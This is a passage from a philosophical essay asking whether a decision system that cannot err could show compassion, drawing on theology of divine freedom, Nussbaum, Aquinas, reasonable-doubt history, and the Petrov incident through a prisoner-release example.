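Long also sees some value in temptation, because it sometimes accurately represents morally important features of a situation. The shopkeeper's daughter has written to oppose the release, and her grief is a real reason against it. A system that felt no pull towards refusing would have missed that reason, which would be an error. It would also be an error to miss what the choice gives up. *The continence of virtue* notes that we would not call a man notably brave for risking his life if he were too tired of life to care.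 It cites several recent writers who think a virtuous person should feel sorrow at what she has to give up, even when she is sure what to do. So the error-free system, if it can feel anything, should not be indifferent, though it may decide without a struggle.

### A God who cannot sin

Theologians and philosophers of religion have argued about a similar being for centuries. Many believers hold that God is essentially good, meaning that he could not exist without being good, and also that people owe him thanks and praise. *The Best Thing in Life is Free* (Timpe, 2018) quotes Augustine's argument that if only a being that can will both good and evil is free, then God is not free. Augustine therefore rejected that account of freedom and wrote of a "blessed necessity" by which God cannot be unjust.

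Howard-Snyder, by contrast, concludes that, given his assumptions, it is rational to thank and praise God only if God is not essentially perfect. He assumes incompatibilism, the view that nobody deserves credit for an act that the past and the laws of nature made inevitable. If God cannot do worse, he argues, then either God could have done better or he could not. If God could have done better, he has knowingly done the worst he could, which earns no credit. If he could not, he has done the best he could, but he could never do anything about the factors that made him do it, so this earns no credit either. The article *Divine Freedom* accepts that God is not essentially morally perfect, because it treats the freedom to do wrong as a great good and infers that God has it.

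Michael Bergmann and Jan Cover tried in 2006 to keep both God's perfection and the thanks. As Timpe reports their paper, they set out an argument with two premises:

- If God is essentially good, his good acts are not free.
- If God does not act freely, nobody has reason to thank him.

They are willing to grant the first premise but reject the second. In their view, God is responsible for a good act if he does it for the right reasons, and this is enough to make him worthy of thanks. Like Howard-Snyder, they think responsibility is incompatible with causal determination, but they say that nothing distinct from God causes him to use his power. This makes their defence of God hard to extend to a machine, because engineers and electricity presumably cause it to act as it does.

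William Rowe's *Response to: Divine Responsibility Without Divine Freedom* (2010) distinguishes between being thankful *that* someone exists and thanking him *for* something. Rowe argues that believers can sensibly be thankful that God exists, but that it makes no sense to thank him for doing the best act he can. Similarly, the prisoner's sister might be very glad that the prison uses an error-free system and still find it odd to write the system a thank-you letter. The letter would be less clearly odd if the system had cared about her brother, since people thank a devoted nurse even when they are certain that she would never have neglected them.

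Timpe thinks God is both free and responsible. He lists three ways an agent can fail to do what there is most reason to do: not knowing the reasons, weighing them badly, and being too weak-willed to act on them. God cannot fail in any of these ways, so he always does what is best, and Timpe regards this as perfect rational agency. An error-free system cannot fail in these ways within its field either. If premise 1 were true, the system would need the capacity for ignorance, bad judgment or weakness before it could earn credit. It is hard to see how adding one of these capacities would make its kindness to the prisoner worth more.

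A related dispute is whether the ability to do wrong is a power. Morriston (2001), in *Omnipotence and necessary moral perfection*, argues that a necessarily good God would lack some conceivable power and so would not be all-powerful. Mawson (2002), in *Omnipotence and necessary moral perfection are compatible*, replies that an all-powerful being must be morally perfect. In a later paper that Timpe quotes, Mawson explains that an ability to act against the balance of reasons could only be a liability for God.

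Human beings may be different, because the freedom to go wrong could be valuable to them for forming their own characters. Morriston (2000), in *What is so good about moral freedom?*, challenges Christian philosophers who use this freedom to help explain why God allows evil. In a passage Timpe quotes, he asks why the absence of this freedom is not a grave defect in God if it is such a great good in human beings. He then asks whether people would not have been better off without it too, if God is none the worse for lacking it.

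In the *Groundwork*, Immanuel Kant calls a will "holy" if it necessarily does what the moral law requires. He says that "ought" does not apply to such a will, because it already wills what it ought to, but he did not think this made it worse than a human will. James (2024), in *Rousseau and Kant on the Moral Value of Compassion*, explains that for Kant, someone who helps others because he is sympathetic by temperament deserves praise and encouragement but not full moral esteem, since he did not choose the character that makes him want to help. Kant also worried that compassion agrees with duty only by accident and might as easily lead someone to do wrong. That worry does not apply to an error-free system, whose concern for the prisoner would never lead it to do wrong.

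James draws a different objection to the system from Kant, who describes compassion as a temporary substitute that nature gave us until reason is strong enough. A being whose reason was always strong enough would not need the substitute, so the error-free system's compassion would be superfluous, though not because the system was unable to do wrong. This follows only if compassion is valuable solely because it gets people to act rightly or teaches them to take others seriously in the first place. But the prisoner may want the right decision and also want whoever makes it to care what happens to him.

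### Cords of steel and cords of character

Howard-Snyder considers an objection based on a retired Special Forces soldier, also called Jones. An obnoxious boy next door torments him every day. Jones has the strength, skill and opportunity to throttle the boy but is far too gentle to do it. According to the objection, Jones is *able* to hurt the boy even though his character makes it impossible that he will, and God is likewise able to do wrong even though he could never bring himself to. The philosopher Bernard Williams used the term "moral incapacity" for this kind of "can't".

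Howard-Snyder is not persuaded, arguing that if Jones's character prevents him from willing to hurt the boy, he is just as unable to do it as he would be if he were tied up with steel cords.

He may be right about the word "able", but the two cases still differ in a way that matters for credit. The man in steel cords may be straining to reach the boy, who would be in danger if someone cut the cords. The gentle man's character does not hold him back from anything he wants to do. If a neighbour praised the first man for his restraint, we would correct her by pointing to the cords. But we could agree with her praise of the second man's kindness by saying that he could not possibly hurt a child.

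Error-free systems could differ in the same way. Imagine one that would gladly leave every dying prisoner in his cell, except that its engineers have added a filter that removes each wrong option before the system can choose it. Another considers refusing, understands what that would mean for a man with five months to live, and rules it out for his sake. The two systems release exactly the same prisoners. The first has no compassion, so the question of credit for compassion does not arise. The second is unable to be cruel because it cares. (Caring alone would not make it error-free, since a caring system with bad information could still keep the wrong man in prison.)

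Howard-Snyder can still appeal to his claim that a person earns no credit for an act if he could never do anything about the factors that made him do it. The gentle soldier may have spent years learning to control his temper, but a system built to care about prisoners had no part in becoming what it is.

### Credit for a character that someone else designed

Morriston invented two groups of people, the "alphas" and the "betas", to test whether the source of people's goodness affects whether they deserve moral praise. Everyone in both groups is naturally good and unable to choose evil. Something outside the alphas made them that way, such as a benevolent God or a favourable heredity and environment, while the betas simply came into existence without a cause. Morriston thinks it would be absurd to give moral praise to the betas but not the alphas. The error-free system resembles an alpha, so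 on his view anyone who would praise a beta should be willing to praise the system.

Timpe agrees that either both groups deserve praise or neither does, but he thinks neither does, because neither has the right kind of history. He adds a third group, the "gammas", who cannot choose evil now but once could, and who became good through their own free choices. He compares them to a drunk driver, who may be too drunk to drive any better but is responsible for her driving because she was in control when she started drinking. Similarly, a gamma who cannot be cruel today can take credit for her kindness because she helped to make herself kind.

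On this view, lacking a designer would not be enough to earn the system moral credit. If it had come together by chance in a scrapyard, it would be a beta and would still earn none. It would need a history of improving through its own choices. Suppose, as before, that it refused every dying prisoner for three years before recognising that this was wrong. It comes closer to being a gamma if its own choices led to the change, but not if engineers retrained it after a newspaper complained, because then it had no hand in its own improvement.

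Such a system might still not qualify, because Timpe requires that nothing outside the agent determined those earlier choices. A computer whose program and inputs fix every step would not meet this requirement, whether or not it made mistakes. Human beings would not meet it either if the past and the laws of nature fix what they do. So Timpe's objection to the alphas depends on where their characters came from, not on their inability to do wrong.

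Timpe gives God full moral credit even though God never formed his own character by choosing between good and evil. He says that creatures need the freedom to do wrong in order to form a good character, whereas God has his character essentially and so does not need that freedom. A system that engineers built to be good does not need it either, since it already has the character. Timpe would answer that the system's character came from outside and God's did not. That difference may be important, but Timpe's view still implies that a being who could never do wrong can deserve credit for doing right.

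Philosophers have drawn a much broader conclusion from cases of outside control. The "manipulation argument" starts from an imagined case, such as one in which scientists secretly arrange a woman's brain so that she will certainly give her savings to a hospice. Many people would hesitate to give her credit for the gift. But it is hard to say what relevant difference there would be if her genes and upbringing had made the gift equally certain. The argument concludes that if earlier causes determine everything people do, nobody deserves credit or blame for anything. Thomas Talbott, who writes about divine freedom, cites Derk Pereboom's *Living Without Free Will* as an important statement of it.

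One could resist that conclusion by finding a relevant difference between scientists and upbringing, or by saying that the woman deserves credit after all. A possible difference is that the scientists may have bypassed the woman's own values. If she was a miser on Monday and they made her generous on Tuesday, one might ask what happened to the person she was before. But the error-free system had no earlier values for its designer to override.

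In *Merit, Meaning, and Human Bondage*, Nomy Arpaly gives a reason to credit people even if circumstances formed their characters. She argues that at some point we have to treat a person as separate from the circumstances that created her. One set of parents might produce a saint, full of good will towards other people, while their neighbours produce a monster who wants only to hurt others. We can trace both characters to their origins, but one person is still a saint and the other a monster.

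The saint's parents deserve credit for how they raised her, but that does not reduce the credit she deserves for how she treats people. In the same way, a designer could deserve credit for building a compassionate system without deserving all the credit for its decisions. A designer who cared nothing for prisoners and built the system to win a government contract might deserve very little, since any compassion in the decision to release the man would not be hers.

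It would be different if the designer had decided this case in advance. Suppose she is the prisoner's cousin and built the system to release him whatever his file contained. The release would then be her decision, and the system would do little more than carry it out. But an error-free system would have refused if he had been faking his illness to get out and hurt someone. It releases him because of what it learns about his cancer, his temper and his sister's house, and its designer may have died before he robbed the shop.

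## The argument that compassion means deciding in doubt and answering for the result

Someone could accept that the error-free system has a good character and still feel that it doesn't do what a compassionate governor does. When the governor sends the prisoner home, she doesn't know that he will behave, and if he stabs a neighbour, she will have to face the neighbour's family. On this view, compassion in grave decisions means taking a risk on someone and answering for the result, and a system that cannot be mistaken seems to risk nothing and have nothing to answer for.

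### What it costs to trust someone

Put some invented numbers on the prisoner's case. Letting a dying man go home is worth 8 points, a new crime costs 50, and keeping him in prison counts as zero. The chance of a new crime is 10 per cent. A judge who knows only this expects

8 − 0.10 × 50 = 3

points from releasing him, so she should let him go. If she treats a hundred such prisoners the same way, all of them go home and about ten commit crimes.

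Now give the same hundred cases to a judge who foresees what each man will do. She releases the ninety who are harmless and keeps the other ten in prison, so she expects

0.90 × 8 = 7.2

points per prisoner. Ten men lose their last months at home, which costs 80 points in all, but ten crimes do not happen, which saves 500.

The judge with foresight does more good, but she trusts nobody, because trusting someone means relying on him although he might let you down. She cannot give people the benefit of the doubt either, because she is certain what they will do. A woman who lets her brother, who used to gamble, carry the rent to the landlord is trusting him, but she would not be if she already knew he would deliver it.

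People care about being trusted, and the prisoner might remember it as the last good thing anyone did for him. But the woman risks her own rent, while a judge who trusts a prisoner mostly risks other people's lives. If the judge could have foreseen the stabbing but chose not to look because she preferred to trust him, it is hard to see what she could tell the widow. Trusting him is reasonable when she has no way to learn more, but her wish to trust him does not justify ignoring what she could find out.

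Some men might also behave well only because somebody took a chance on them, an effect these numbers leave out. A judge who foresees everything could not give them that reason, so she might foresee that they would offend and keep them in. Fewer than ninety men would then be harmless under her, but she would still do better than the trusting judge if at least 38 were, because 38 × 8 is 304 and the trusting judge's total is 300.

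Compassion does not always involve a risk. A nurse who gives morphine to a patient in pain may be certain that he needs it and that it will help. When someone takes a risk for another person's sake, it shows how much she cares, since an indifferent person wouldn't take it. But she could care just as much if there were no risk. The judge with foresight could also care about the ten men she keeps in prison.

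### A system that never errs can still take a chance

An error-free system does not have to know the future. If it can learn nothing beyond the 10 per cent figure, it faces the same choice as the judge in doubt and releases the prisoner for the same expected gain of 3 points. If the chance of a new crime is *p*, release is worth 8 − 50*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 16 per cent. The system would release everyone below that line, knowing that some of them would probably hurt people.

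A more realistic system would know something about each man. Medical and prison records might divide the hundred into seventy men with a 4 per cent chance of a new crime and thirty with a 24 per cent chance, which keeps the average at 10 per cent. Releasing a man from the safer group would then be worth 6 points and releasing one from the other group minus 4, so the system would release only the seventy.

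| What the decision-maker knows | Men released | Crimes expected | Points per prisoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 10 per cent average | 100 | 10 | 3 |
| Which group each man belongs to | 70 | About 3 | 4.2 |
| What each man will do | 90 | 0 | 7.2 |

About 23 of the 30 men who die in prison would have hurt nobody if released. The system has made no mistake about them, because no information available to it distinguished them from the others.

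The system also takes a chance on each of the seventy. Taking a chance can be gambling rather than trust, as when a man bets on a horse. A system that cared only about its total of points would be gambling, but so would a human judge who cared only about hers. If the judge takes the chance because she is concerned for the prisoner, it looks much more like trust, and she doesn't have to be capable of a mistake to have that concern.

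A human judge has one doubt that the system lacks, which is whether her own judgement is sound. She may wonder whether 10 per cent is the right figure, or whether she is biased against the prisoner because of his temper. Such self-doubt can make people gentler, but it can also make them harsher. A governor who suspects she is being sentimental may refuse to release a man she would otherwise have freed.

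### Remorse and the person who answers

The argument also holds that compassion means answering for the result afterwards. A person who can do wrong can feel remorse, apologise and accept punishment, and perhaps a decision-maker who could do none of these things would not be taking the prisoner's life seriously.

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) tells a story about Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live for another ten years in worse health. Adam consults a phone app that predicts what a panel of ethics experts would advise, does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

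Sparrow thinks Adam is foolish, although nobody would call a man foolish for using an app to calculate compound interest. Sparrow follows the philosopher Raimond Gaita in holding that a moral problem belongs to a particular person in a way that a sum does not. If things turn out badly, Adam's remorse will be about his own decision, whatever the app advised. Sparrow argues that no decision could belong to a machine in this way, because we cannot make sense of a machine feeling remorse. To do so, we would have to be able to imagine guilt ruining its life or forgiveness transforming it.

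Sparrow argues that machines do not have the kind of lives that could show they understand what is at stake, or the faces and bodies that let us tell real remorse from pretence. These reasons have little to do with accuracy. A machine that got half its cases wrong would still lack these things. Sparrow's argument would not count against a human judge who could not get a case wrong, because she would still have them.

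One of Sparrow's points supports the view that an error-free system could be compassionate. He reports Gaita's view that shallow or sentimental thinking is itself a way of being wrong about a moral question, not just a cause of wrong answers. The same goes for meanness, so a governor who refused the prisoner out of spite would have gone wrong even if refusal was the right result. By that standard, a decision-maker that could not go wrong could not be mean either, and would have to be compassionate wherever good judgment required it. Sparrow would reply that no machine could meet the standard, since he thinks machines can be neither wise nor foolish. That is a reason to doubt that a machine could be error-free in moral matters, but it does not show that freedom from error rules out compassion.

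In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Gogoshin (2023) questions whether remorse is necessary. Gogoshin accepts that people often choose better because they imagine how guilty they would feel, and that we tend to trust others' good will only when we see that they can feel remorse. But Gogoshin suggests this may be true only of human morality, and that a machine might notice that something mattered morally, and be moved by it, without being able to feel remorse. The paper does not describe how such a machine would work.

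Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, points out that it is also unclear whether critics like Sparrow reject only full artificial moral agents or more limited systems that are moral in how they function as well. We have already assumed that the error-free system makes the right decisions, so only the claim about full moral agency counts against it.

If the machine cannot answer for its decisions, someone else has to. Sparrow assigns the responsibility to its designers or users, and *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) reports that most critics who have considered the question think it must always rest with a human being. The paper also warns against blaming people for things they could not control. The neighbour's family might therefore take their anger to the minister who bought the system. They could hold the minister to account, but the minister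 may never have heard of the prisoner and may not care about him. The prisoner's sister cares about him but answers to nobody for the decision. It is sensible to demand accountability from anyone with power over prisoners, but that is a separate demand from compassion.

### Regret without a mistake

People feel remorse for bad decisions, but they also suffer over harm they caused without being at fault. Bernard Williams called this second feeling agent-regret. He imagined a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own, and expected him to feel something that a bystander would not. Wojtowicz, in *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, explains that the driver regrets that *he* killed the child, not just that the child died. Agent-regret differs from guilt because the driver recognises that he did nothing wrong.

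Wojtowicz discusses a real woman, under the pseudonym Patricia, who hit and killed a motorcyclist after the sun blinded her. Her friends kept telling her it was just an accident, which made her angry, and she wrote to the state's attorney asking him to put her away. Wojtowicz treats Patricia as not at fault, and suggests that punishment appealed to her because it would at least have recognised that she had done something. Her friends were right that she was not to blame, but they made the death sound like something that merely happened to her.

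The question in Sussman's *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (2014) matters for the error-free system, because a system that cannot reason badly would not feel agent-regret if the feeling were irrational. Wojtowicz's account suggests that it need not be irrational. The driver did kill the child, he is right to think this terrible, and he does not falsely believe that he drove badly. So if the system can feel anything, it could regret releasing a man who went on to kill, while knowing that the decision was right. It might have even more reason to regret the 23 harmless men who died in prison, because no prisoner's choice came between its refusal to release them and what they lost.

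How a system should act on such regret is less clear. Wojtowicz reports that Sussman and the philosopher Jordan MacKenzie think a faultless driver should put up with the resentment of the people he has harmed, for their sake. Wojtowicz worries that this treats the driver too much like a drunk driver, and looks to restorative justice and the law on accidental harm for a response that takes the harm seriously without blaming anyone. A system could do some of this by acknowledging its part in what happened and explaining its decision to the neighbour's family, though this might not comfort them.

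Williams also thought that a person could do the best thing available and still do something wrong. His example was Agamemnon, the king in Greek legend who sacrificed his daughter so that his fleet could sail to Troy. Fives (2024) describes the objection that nobody can face a choice in which every option is wrong, and says that Williams blamed it on modern ideas about morality.

Williams contrasted moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs. If one witness puts a suspect in London at noon and another puts him in Leeds, at least one of them must be wrong. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he held that reason does not require us to think every moral conflict can be eliminated in the same way.

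The prisoner's case may be such a conflict. He has a claim to die near his sister, and the shopkeeper's daughter may have a claim that her father's killer serve his sentence. If Williams is right, the system could make the best choice by releasing him and still wrong her and owe her an apology. "Cannot choose wrongly" would then have to mean that the system never passes over a better option, since in some cases nobody can avoid wronging someone. A philosopher who rejects such dilemmas would say that her claim was a reason that the system weighed and found too weak, so it owes her an explanation and sympathy but no apology.

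### Jurors who doubt themselves

In the January 2026 film *Mercy*, an AI judge in Los Angeles tries people in 90 minutes and executes those whose "guilt score" is too high. A police officer accused of murdering his wife must lower his score from 97.5 per cent to 92 to survive. Chakravarti argues in *AI is showing up in court cases* that a score like this cannot replace a jury's verdict, even if AI tools keep improving.

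Jurors may convict only if the prosecution has proved guilt "beyond a reasonable doubt". In Chakravarti's view, an AI tool measures how much uncertainty there is, while jurors also have to consider what kind it is, and whether it calls for more discussion or means that the evidence is too weak. The possibility of hurting an innocent person ought to weigh on jurors, who can be confident enough to convict and still know that they might be wrong.

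An error-free judge would share some of this doubt. If the film's scores were calibrated, about seven of every hundred defendants with a score of 93 per cent would be innocent, and a judge who could not make a moral error would have to take those seven seriously before setting a threshold. It would lack only the suspicion that it had misjudged the evidence. That suspicion protects defendants from fallible jurors, but they would not need that protection from a judge that could not misjudge evidence.

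Chakravarti draws on the legal historian James Whitman, whose account of the reasonable doubt rule is less flattering to jurors. In History News Network's *What Are the Origins of "Reasonable Doubt"?*, Whitman explains that Christians once regarded convicting an innocent person as a potential mortal sin, and that a judge who imposed death or mutilation while in doubt put his own salvation at risk. English jurors in the late eighteenth century still had this fear. According to Whitman, courts adopted the reasonable doubt formula to make conviction easier, by assuring jurors that they could convict without endangering their souls.

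*Reasonable Doubt and the History of the Criminal Trial*, Gallanis's review of Whitman's book, dates the appearance of the reasonable doubt formula at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, to the mid-1780s. The American Revolution had stopped Britain from transporting convicts to the colonies, so a guilty verdict was more likely to mean death, and Whitman suggests that jurors needed more coaxing to convict. John Langbein has instead suggested a connection with the arrival of defence lawyers, which Whitman rejects.

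Gallanis also doubts that medieval trials were as little concerned with facts as Whitman thinks. In Norfolk in 1198, a trial by ordeal cleared a woman accused of homicide, and the jury then reported a rumour that three men had done it. The jurors evidently had not known who was guilty.

If Whitman is right, the rule began with jurors' concern for themselves, which is not compassion for the person on trial. Some of the other comforts he describes also helped judges avoid answering for the result, such as a saying of Augustine's, repeated by medieval lawyers, that when a man is justly killed, "it is the law that kills him, not you". The rule's origin does not determine what it means now, and a modern juror may well hesitate for the defendant's sake. But her hesitation is then compassionate because she cares about the defendant, since knowing that she could be wrong is not enough by itself to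 make it so.

AI systems can already talk about reasonable doubt. The UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* describes a mock trial in which ChatGPT leaned towards convicting a teenager of helping in a robbery, then changed its position after exchanges with two other chatbots because the evidence of his intent was ambiguous. Nordstrom's *The future of automated justice* reports that all three settled on "not guilty" after 13 minutes, whereas the human decision-maker in the original case had reached the opposite result. The chatbots' arguments were sensible, but they are weak evidence that anything troubled them. Matthew Kotzen, a UNC philosopher, told the law school that it is "dramatically unsettled" whether such systems have anything like genuine belief.

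### Petrov's choice

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning base near Moscow when the computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He was instructed to report an attack to his superiors, who might then have launched their own missiles. Instead, he phoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. Twenty-three minutes later, no missiles had struck, and he knew he had been right.

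Most of the reasons Petrov gave in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) were reasons to doubt the equipment, so his story does not clearly show that relying on a human being who has doubts and cares about people is safer than relying on a machine. Radar operators had seen no missiles, and the alert had passed 28 or 29 checks, which struck him as suspiciously clear. Investigators later found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. An error-free system would not have made that mistake, and given only the satellite data, it would not have treated the alarm as more reliable than the data justified.

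Those reasons left Petrov unsure, and he put the odds at 50-50. He told Shuster (2017), in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*, that he did not want to be the one responsible for starting a third world war. An officer who cared more about hitting back could have looked at the same odds and reported an attack, so Petrov's values must have made a difference. They may have included compassion for the people a war would kill, but his remark would also fit a dread of having their deaths on his conscience, like the dread of Whitman's jurors. An error-free system that faced the same odds and cared about the same people could have made the same choice. Petrov used the story to warn about human error, telling Shuster that launching a nuclear weapon still takes a person, "and a person can always make a mistake".

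To separate compassion from doubt, we would have to imagine that the missiles were real and Petrov knew it. If he had still kept quiet because he could not bear to help kill millions of Americans, he would have acted out of compassion without any doubt. He does not say in either interview what he would have done if he had been sure.

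## The view that compassion rests on understanding and care

According to the opposing view, compassion requires only understanding what will happen to other people and caring about it. Even a Petrov with no doubts could have acted with compassion if he understood and cared about what would happen to the people his own side would kill. Defenders of this view agree that hardship and weakness often teach people to care, but they deny that either is part of compassion.

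### Three judgments about a person who suffers

Martha Nussbaum (2001), in the chapter *Compassion* of *Upheavals of Thought*, starts from Aristotle's account of pity, which she breaks into three beliefs: that the suffering is serious, that it is undeserved, and that something similar could happen to the onlooker or a loved one. She keeps the first two and replaces the third with the judgment that the sufferer's good is one of the onlooker's own ends. She calls this judgment "eudaimonistic", from the Greek word for a flourishing life, because the onlooker's own life goes worse if the sufferer's does.

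The onlooker has to decide for herself whether the suffering is serious, because sufferers can be wrong about it. In one of Nussbaum's examples, a Roman aristocrat weeps because a shipment of peacocks' tongues has not arrived in time for his dinner party. He begs his friend Seneca for pity, and Seneca laughs. In another, a badly undernourished woman in rural India thinks her life is going well because she has never known what it is like to feel healthy. Development workers who hear about her are still moved. Nussbaum also borrows Adam Smith's case of a man who has lost his reason and laughs and sings because he has no idea that anything is wrong.

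In cases like these, people who misjudge the situation will overlook someone who needs their compassion. Anyone who took the Indian woman at her word would feel no compassion for her. People also make mistakes about blame. Nussbaum draws on the sociologist Candace Clark, who found that Americans had been slow to see sexual assault as a misfortune because they thought the woman had brought it on herself, for instance by walking alone somewhere dangerous. Juries often find it hard to sympathise with a defendant whose class and background differ from theirs. An error-free system would make none of these mistakes, so on this account fallibility looks more like an obstacle to compassion than a source of it.

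Carr (1999), in *Pity and Compassion as Social Virtues*, objects to giving the onlooker so much authority. In an example he takes from the philosopher Lawrence Blum, a father is distressed because his son has joined the CIA. A neighbour who would be proud of such a son can still see why it hurts the father, and feel for him. Carr thinks that even the aristocrat's misery is real, and that Seneca could have felt compassion for it if he had tried to understand the man's values. An error-free system would not have to take sides here, because it could know both that a dinner party matters very little and exactly how wretched its host feels.

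The condition that suffering be undeserved does not exclude the prisoner, whose cancer is not his fault. Nussbaum allows compassion for whatever part of someone's suffering goes beyond his fault. She also allows some compassion for faults that come with a condition nobody chose. She says we may feel it for a teenager arrested for drunk driving, because a certain blindness is part of being sixteen, but not for a teenager who has tortured and killed a dog.

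Nussbaum adds a condition on the onlooker, which she takes from Sophocles' play about the death of Heracles. His son Hyllus says that human beings may have compassion for Heracles, but the gods ought to be ashamed, because their negligence caused his agony. Nussbaum infers that nobody can have compassion for suffering she has culpably caused, because weeping over it would be hypocritical. This is probably too strict, since a careless driver can surely feel both guilt and compassion towards a cyclist he has knocked down. But her point does count against Seneca's suggestion that having done wrong prepares people to be merciful. If a parole board deprived the prisoner of three months with his sister by losing his first application, its members should apologize before offering him sympathy.

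### Whether a perfect being could feel compassion

Nussbaum asks whether the thought "this could happen to me" is part of compassion or only helps people feel it. Aristotle and Rousseau thought that people who lacked this thought would be indifferent to suffering. Nussbaum grants that a being with no experience of pain might not grasp what suffering is and might treat sufferers clumsily, as the Greek gods often do. But she sees this as a limit on their understanding, and a being that understood suffering perfectly would not have that limit.

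Traditional stories about compassionate gods are of limited help because most of these gods meet Aristotle's condition in some way. Zeus weeps for Sarpedon, his son. The Christian God suffers and dies as a man. In Buddhism, a bodhisattva, who has vowed to help all beings escape suffering, has experienced the ills he pities. Nussbaum therefore argues from the idea of a god. An omniscient god ought to know what suffering means to people without thinking about its own prospects, and a loving god would be intensely concerned about them without having anything of its own at risk. She concludes that compassion does not strictly require similar possibilities, though human beings usually need the thought of them because they find it hard to care about others except through what they already care about.

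One of her examples shows how powerful that thought can be. The historian Christopher Browning describes a man who refused to help shoot a group of Jews because there were children among them and he was a father of three. Being a father helped him see that killing these children was terrible. But it would have been just as terrible if he had been childless, and a being that could see this without that help would not need to have children.

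Carr quotes a 1996 article in which Nussbaum had earlier seemed to treat all three of Aristotle's beliefs as necessary, and he answers it with another of Blum's examples. A person can have compassion for someone with napalm burns while believing that she herself will never be burned by napalm. This refutes the requirement if "similar" means the same injury, but not if she only has to be able to suffer. Blum himself thinks compassion involves seeing suffering as the kind of thing that could happen to anyone. To test this looser version, we need a being that cannot suffer any harm of its own, like the god in Nussbaum's later argument.

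That argument depends on the assumption that the god is loving as well as omniscient. Nussbaum adapts a case from Adam Smith in which someone learns that a stranger in the street has just lost her only child to a drunk driver. He believes it, and he knows that it is terrible, that it was not her fault, and that it could happen to him. He may still walk on, thinking about lunch. Nussbaum explains his indifference by saying that the woman's good is not among his ends, and perhaps that he has not really judged her loss to be bad from his own point of view.

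The man in the street may not have made a mistake. If the judgment he lacks is only a report of his own goals, it would be false, and he is right not to believe it. An error-free system could then be just as indifferent to the prisoner. But Nussbaum also describes the sufferer as "an end whose good is to be promoted", which seems to be a claim about what he *should* care about. If that claim is true, he has missed something that an error-free system would not. Even then, someone can believe they should care about a person without actually caring, as when they visit a relative only out of duty. Freedom from error would remove many obstacles to compassion, but it might not be enough to produce it.

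Carr thinks a compassionate person must also suffer, because he takes the word "compassion" to mean, in part, that two people share an experience of suffering. He would say that we can pity Smith's madman, who feels no distress, but cannot have compassion for him. On this account, the system would have to suffer with the prisoner in some way, although it would not have to be at risk of cancer or capable of a mistake.

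Nussbaum doubts that pain is a separate ingredient of compassion. If the pain is a lump in the throat or a knot in the stomach, people vary too much for any one such feeling to be necessary, and some compassionate people may notice nothing. If it is mental pain *at* someone's misfortune, she finds it hard to distinguish from seeing the misfortune as terrible and minding about it. When someone makes all the right judgments about her own child's loss and feels nothing, Nussbaum says that the news has not sunk in. That is often true, but if every lack of feeling counts as a lack of real belief, no example could show that she was wrong.

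### Aquinas on love and defect

Thomas Aquinas addressed the problem of a perfect being's compassion in the thirteenth century. In one article of his *Summa Theologiae*, he asks *Whether the reason for taking pity is a defect in the person who pities*. Translators render his Latin word *misericordia* as "pity" or "mercy". It means sorrow over another person's misery that moves us to help, so it is much closer to compassion than to a judge's leniency. A "defect" here is any lack or affliction, such as illness or weakness, and need not be a mistake or a moral failing.

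The article begins with an objection. The Bible says that God is merciful, and God has no defects, so pity cannot come from a defect. On the other side, pity is a kind of sorrow, and people feel sorrow because something is wrong with them. Aquinas reasons as follows:

1. To pity someone is to grieve over that person's distress.
2. People grieve over their own ills.
3. So a person who pities someone must regard the other's distress as her own.

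Aquinas thinks there are two ways a person can come to grieve over someone else's injury as if it were her own. The first is through love, because a person who loves a friend regards him as another self. The second is through what Aquinas calls "real union", when the trouble is close enough to reach her too. He uses the second to explain Aristotle's observations about who feels pity.

The prisoner's sister takes the first route. She grieves over his cancer because she loves him, and she would grieve just as much if she knew she would stay in perfect health until ninety. A man in the next cell who has found a lump in his own neck may take the second, because he sees in the prisoner what might happen to him. Aquinas concludes that a defect is always the reason for pity, by one route or the other. But he answers the objection by saying that God takes pity on us "through love alone", so a being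 with nothing to fear can still have pity.

Aquinas also allows compassion for people who brought their misery on themselves. In *Mercy*, the set of articles to which this one belongs, he says that wrongdoing as such calls for punishment because it is voluntary, but that we can pity the wrongdoer for the unwanted things it may bring him. *The Christian Virtue of Mercy* (2005) traces this departure from Aristotle to the Gospel of Matthew, where Jesus pities the crowds, who on one of Aquinas's readings were miserable because of their own sins. By this standard, one could have compassion for the prisoner over his eleven years away from his sister as well as over his cancer.

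If pity is grief and God does not grieve, it is unclear how God can pity anyone. Aquinas answers elsewhere in the *Summa*, in *Whether mercy can be attributed to God?*, that mercy belongs to God in its effect and not as a passion. On this view, God does not feel sorrow over misery, but removing it belongs to him more than to anyone.

By itself this would be a poor account of compassion, because the cost-cutting prison accountant would qualify. But in *Mercy*, Aquinas distinguishes sorrow as a passion, which belongs to our bodily nature, from sorrow as a movement of the will, in which a person is displeased by what is bad for someone else. Susan Waldstein, in Church Life Journal's *What Makes Mercy an Attribute of God?*, says similarly that God has no passions but that human suffering displeases his will, because he loves everything he has made. God would then recognise the suffering, care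 about it for the sufferer's sake and act to relieve it, all without emotional disturbance. The accountant is not displeased by the prisoner's pain, and would leave him in prison if cancer drugs were cheap.

Some of Aquinas's followers think that God is more merciful because he feels no sorrow. *Mercy in the Thomist Tradition* (2016) reports an argument by the theologian Romanus Cessario that only someone free from a misery can relieve it, just as only someone who is not poor can relieve poverty. The example is weak, because poor people often feed one another. But suffering can get in the way of helping. Aquinas notes that people in great fear are too absorbed in their own state to pay attention to anyone else's.

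Other writers find a God without sorrow harder to accept. *The Christian Virtue of Mercy* calls the claim that God feels no pity "initially troubling", and *The Nature of God's Love and Forgiveness* (1993) asks whether a God who is good in the best possible way feels sorrow on our behalf. Even Waldstein holds that mercy is most intense when whoever shows it bears the other's misery. In Christian belief, God did this by becoming a man who could suffer. Her human example is Saint Damien, who went to live with the lepers of Molokai, caught leprosy, and said "we lepers" when he preached. His illness may have made his company valuable in a way that no healthy priest's could be. But he went to the island because he already cared about the people there, so his compassion cannot have depended on catching the disease.

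### Compassion without delusion

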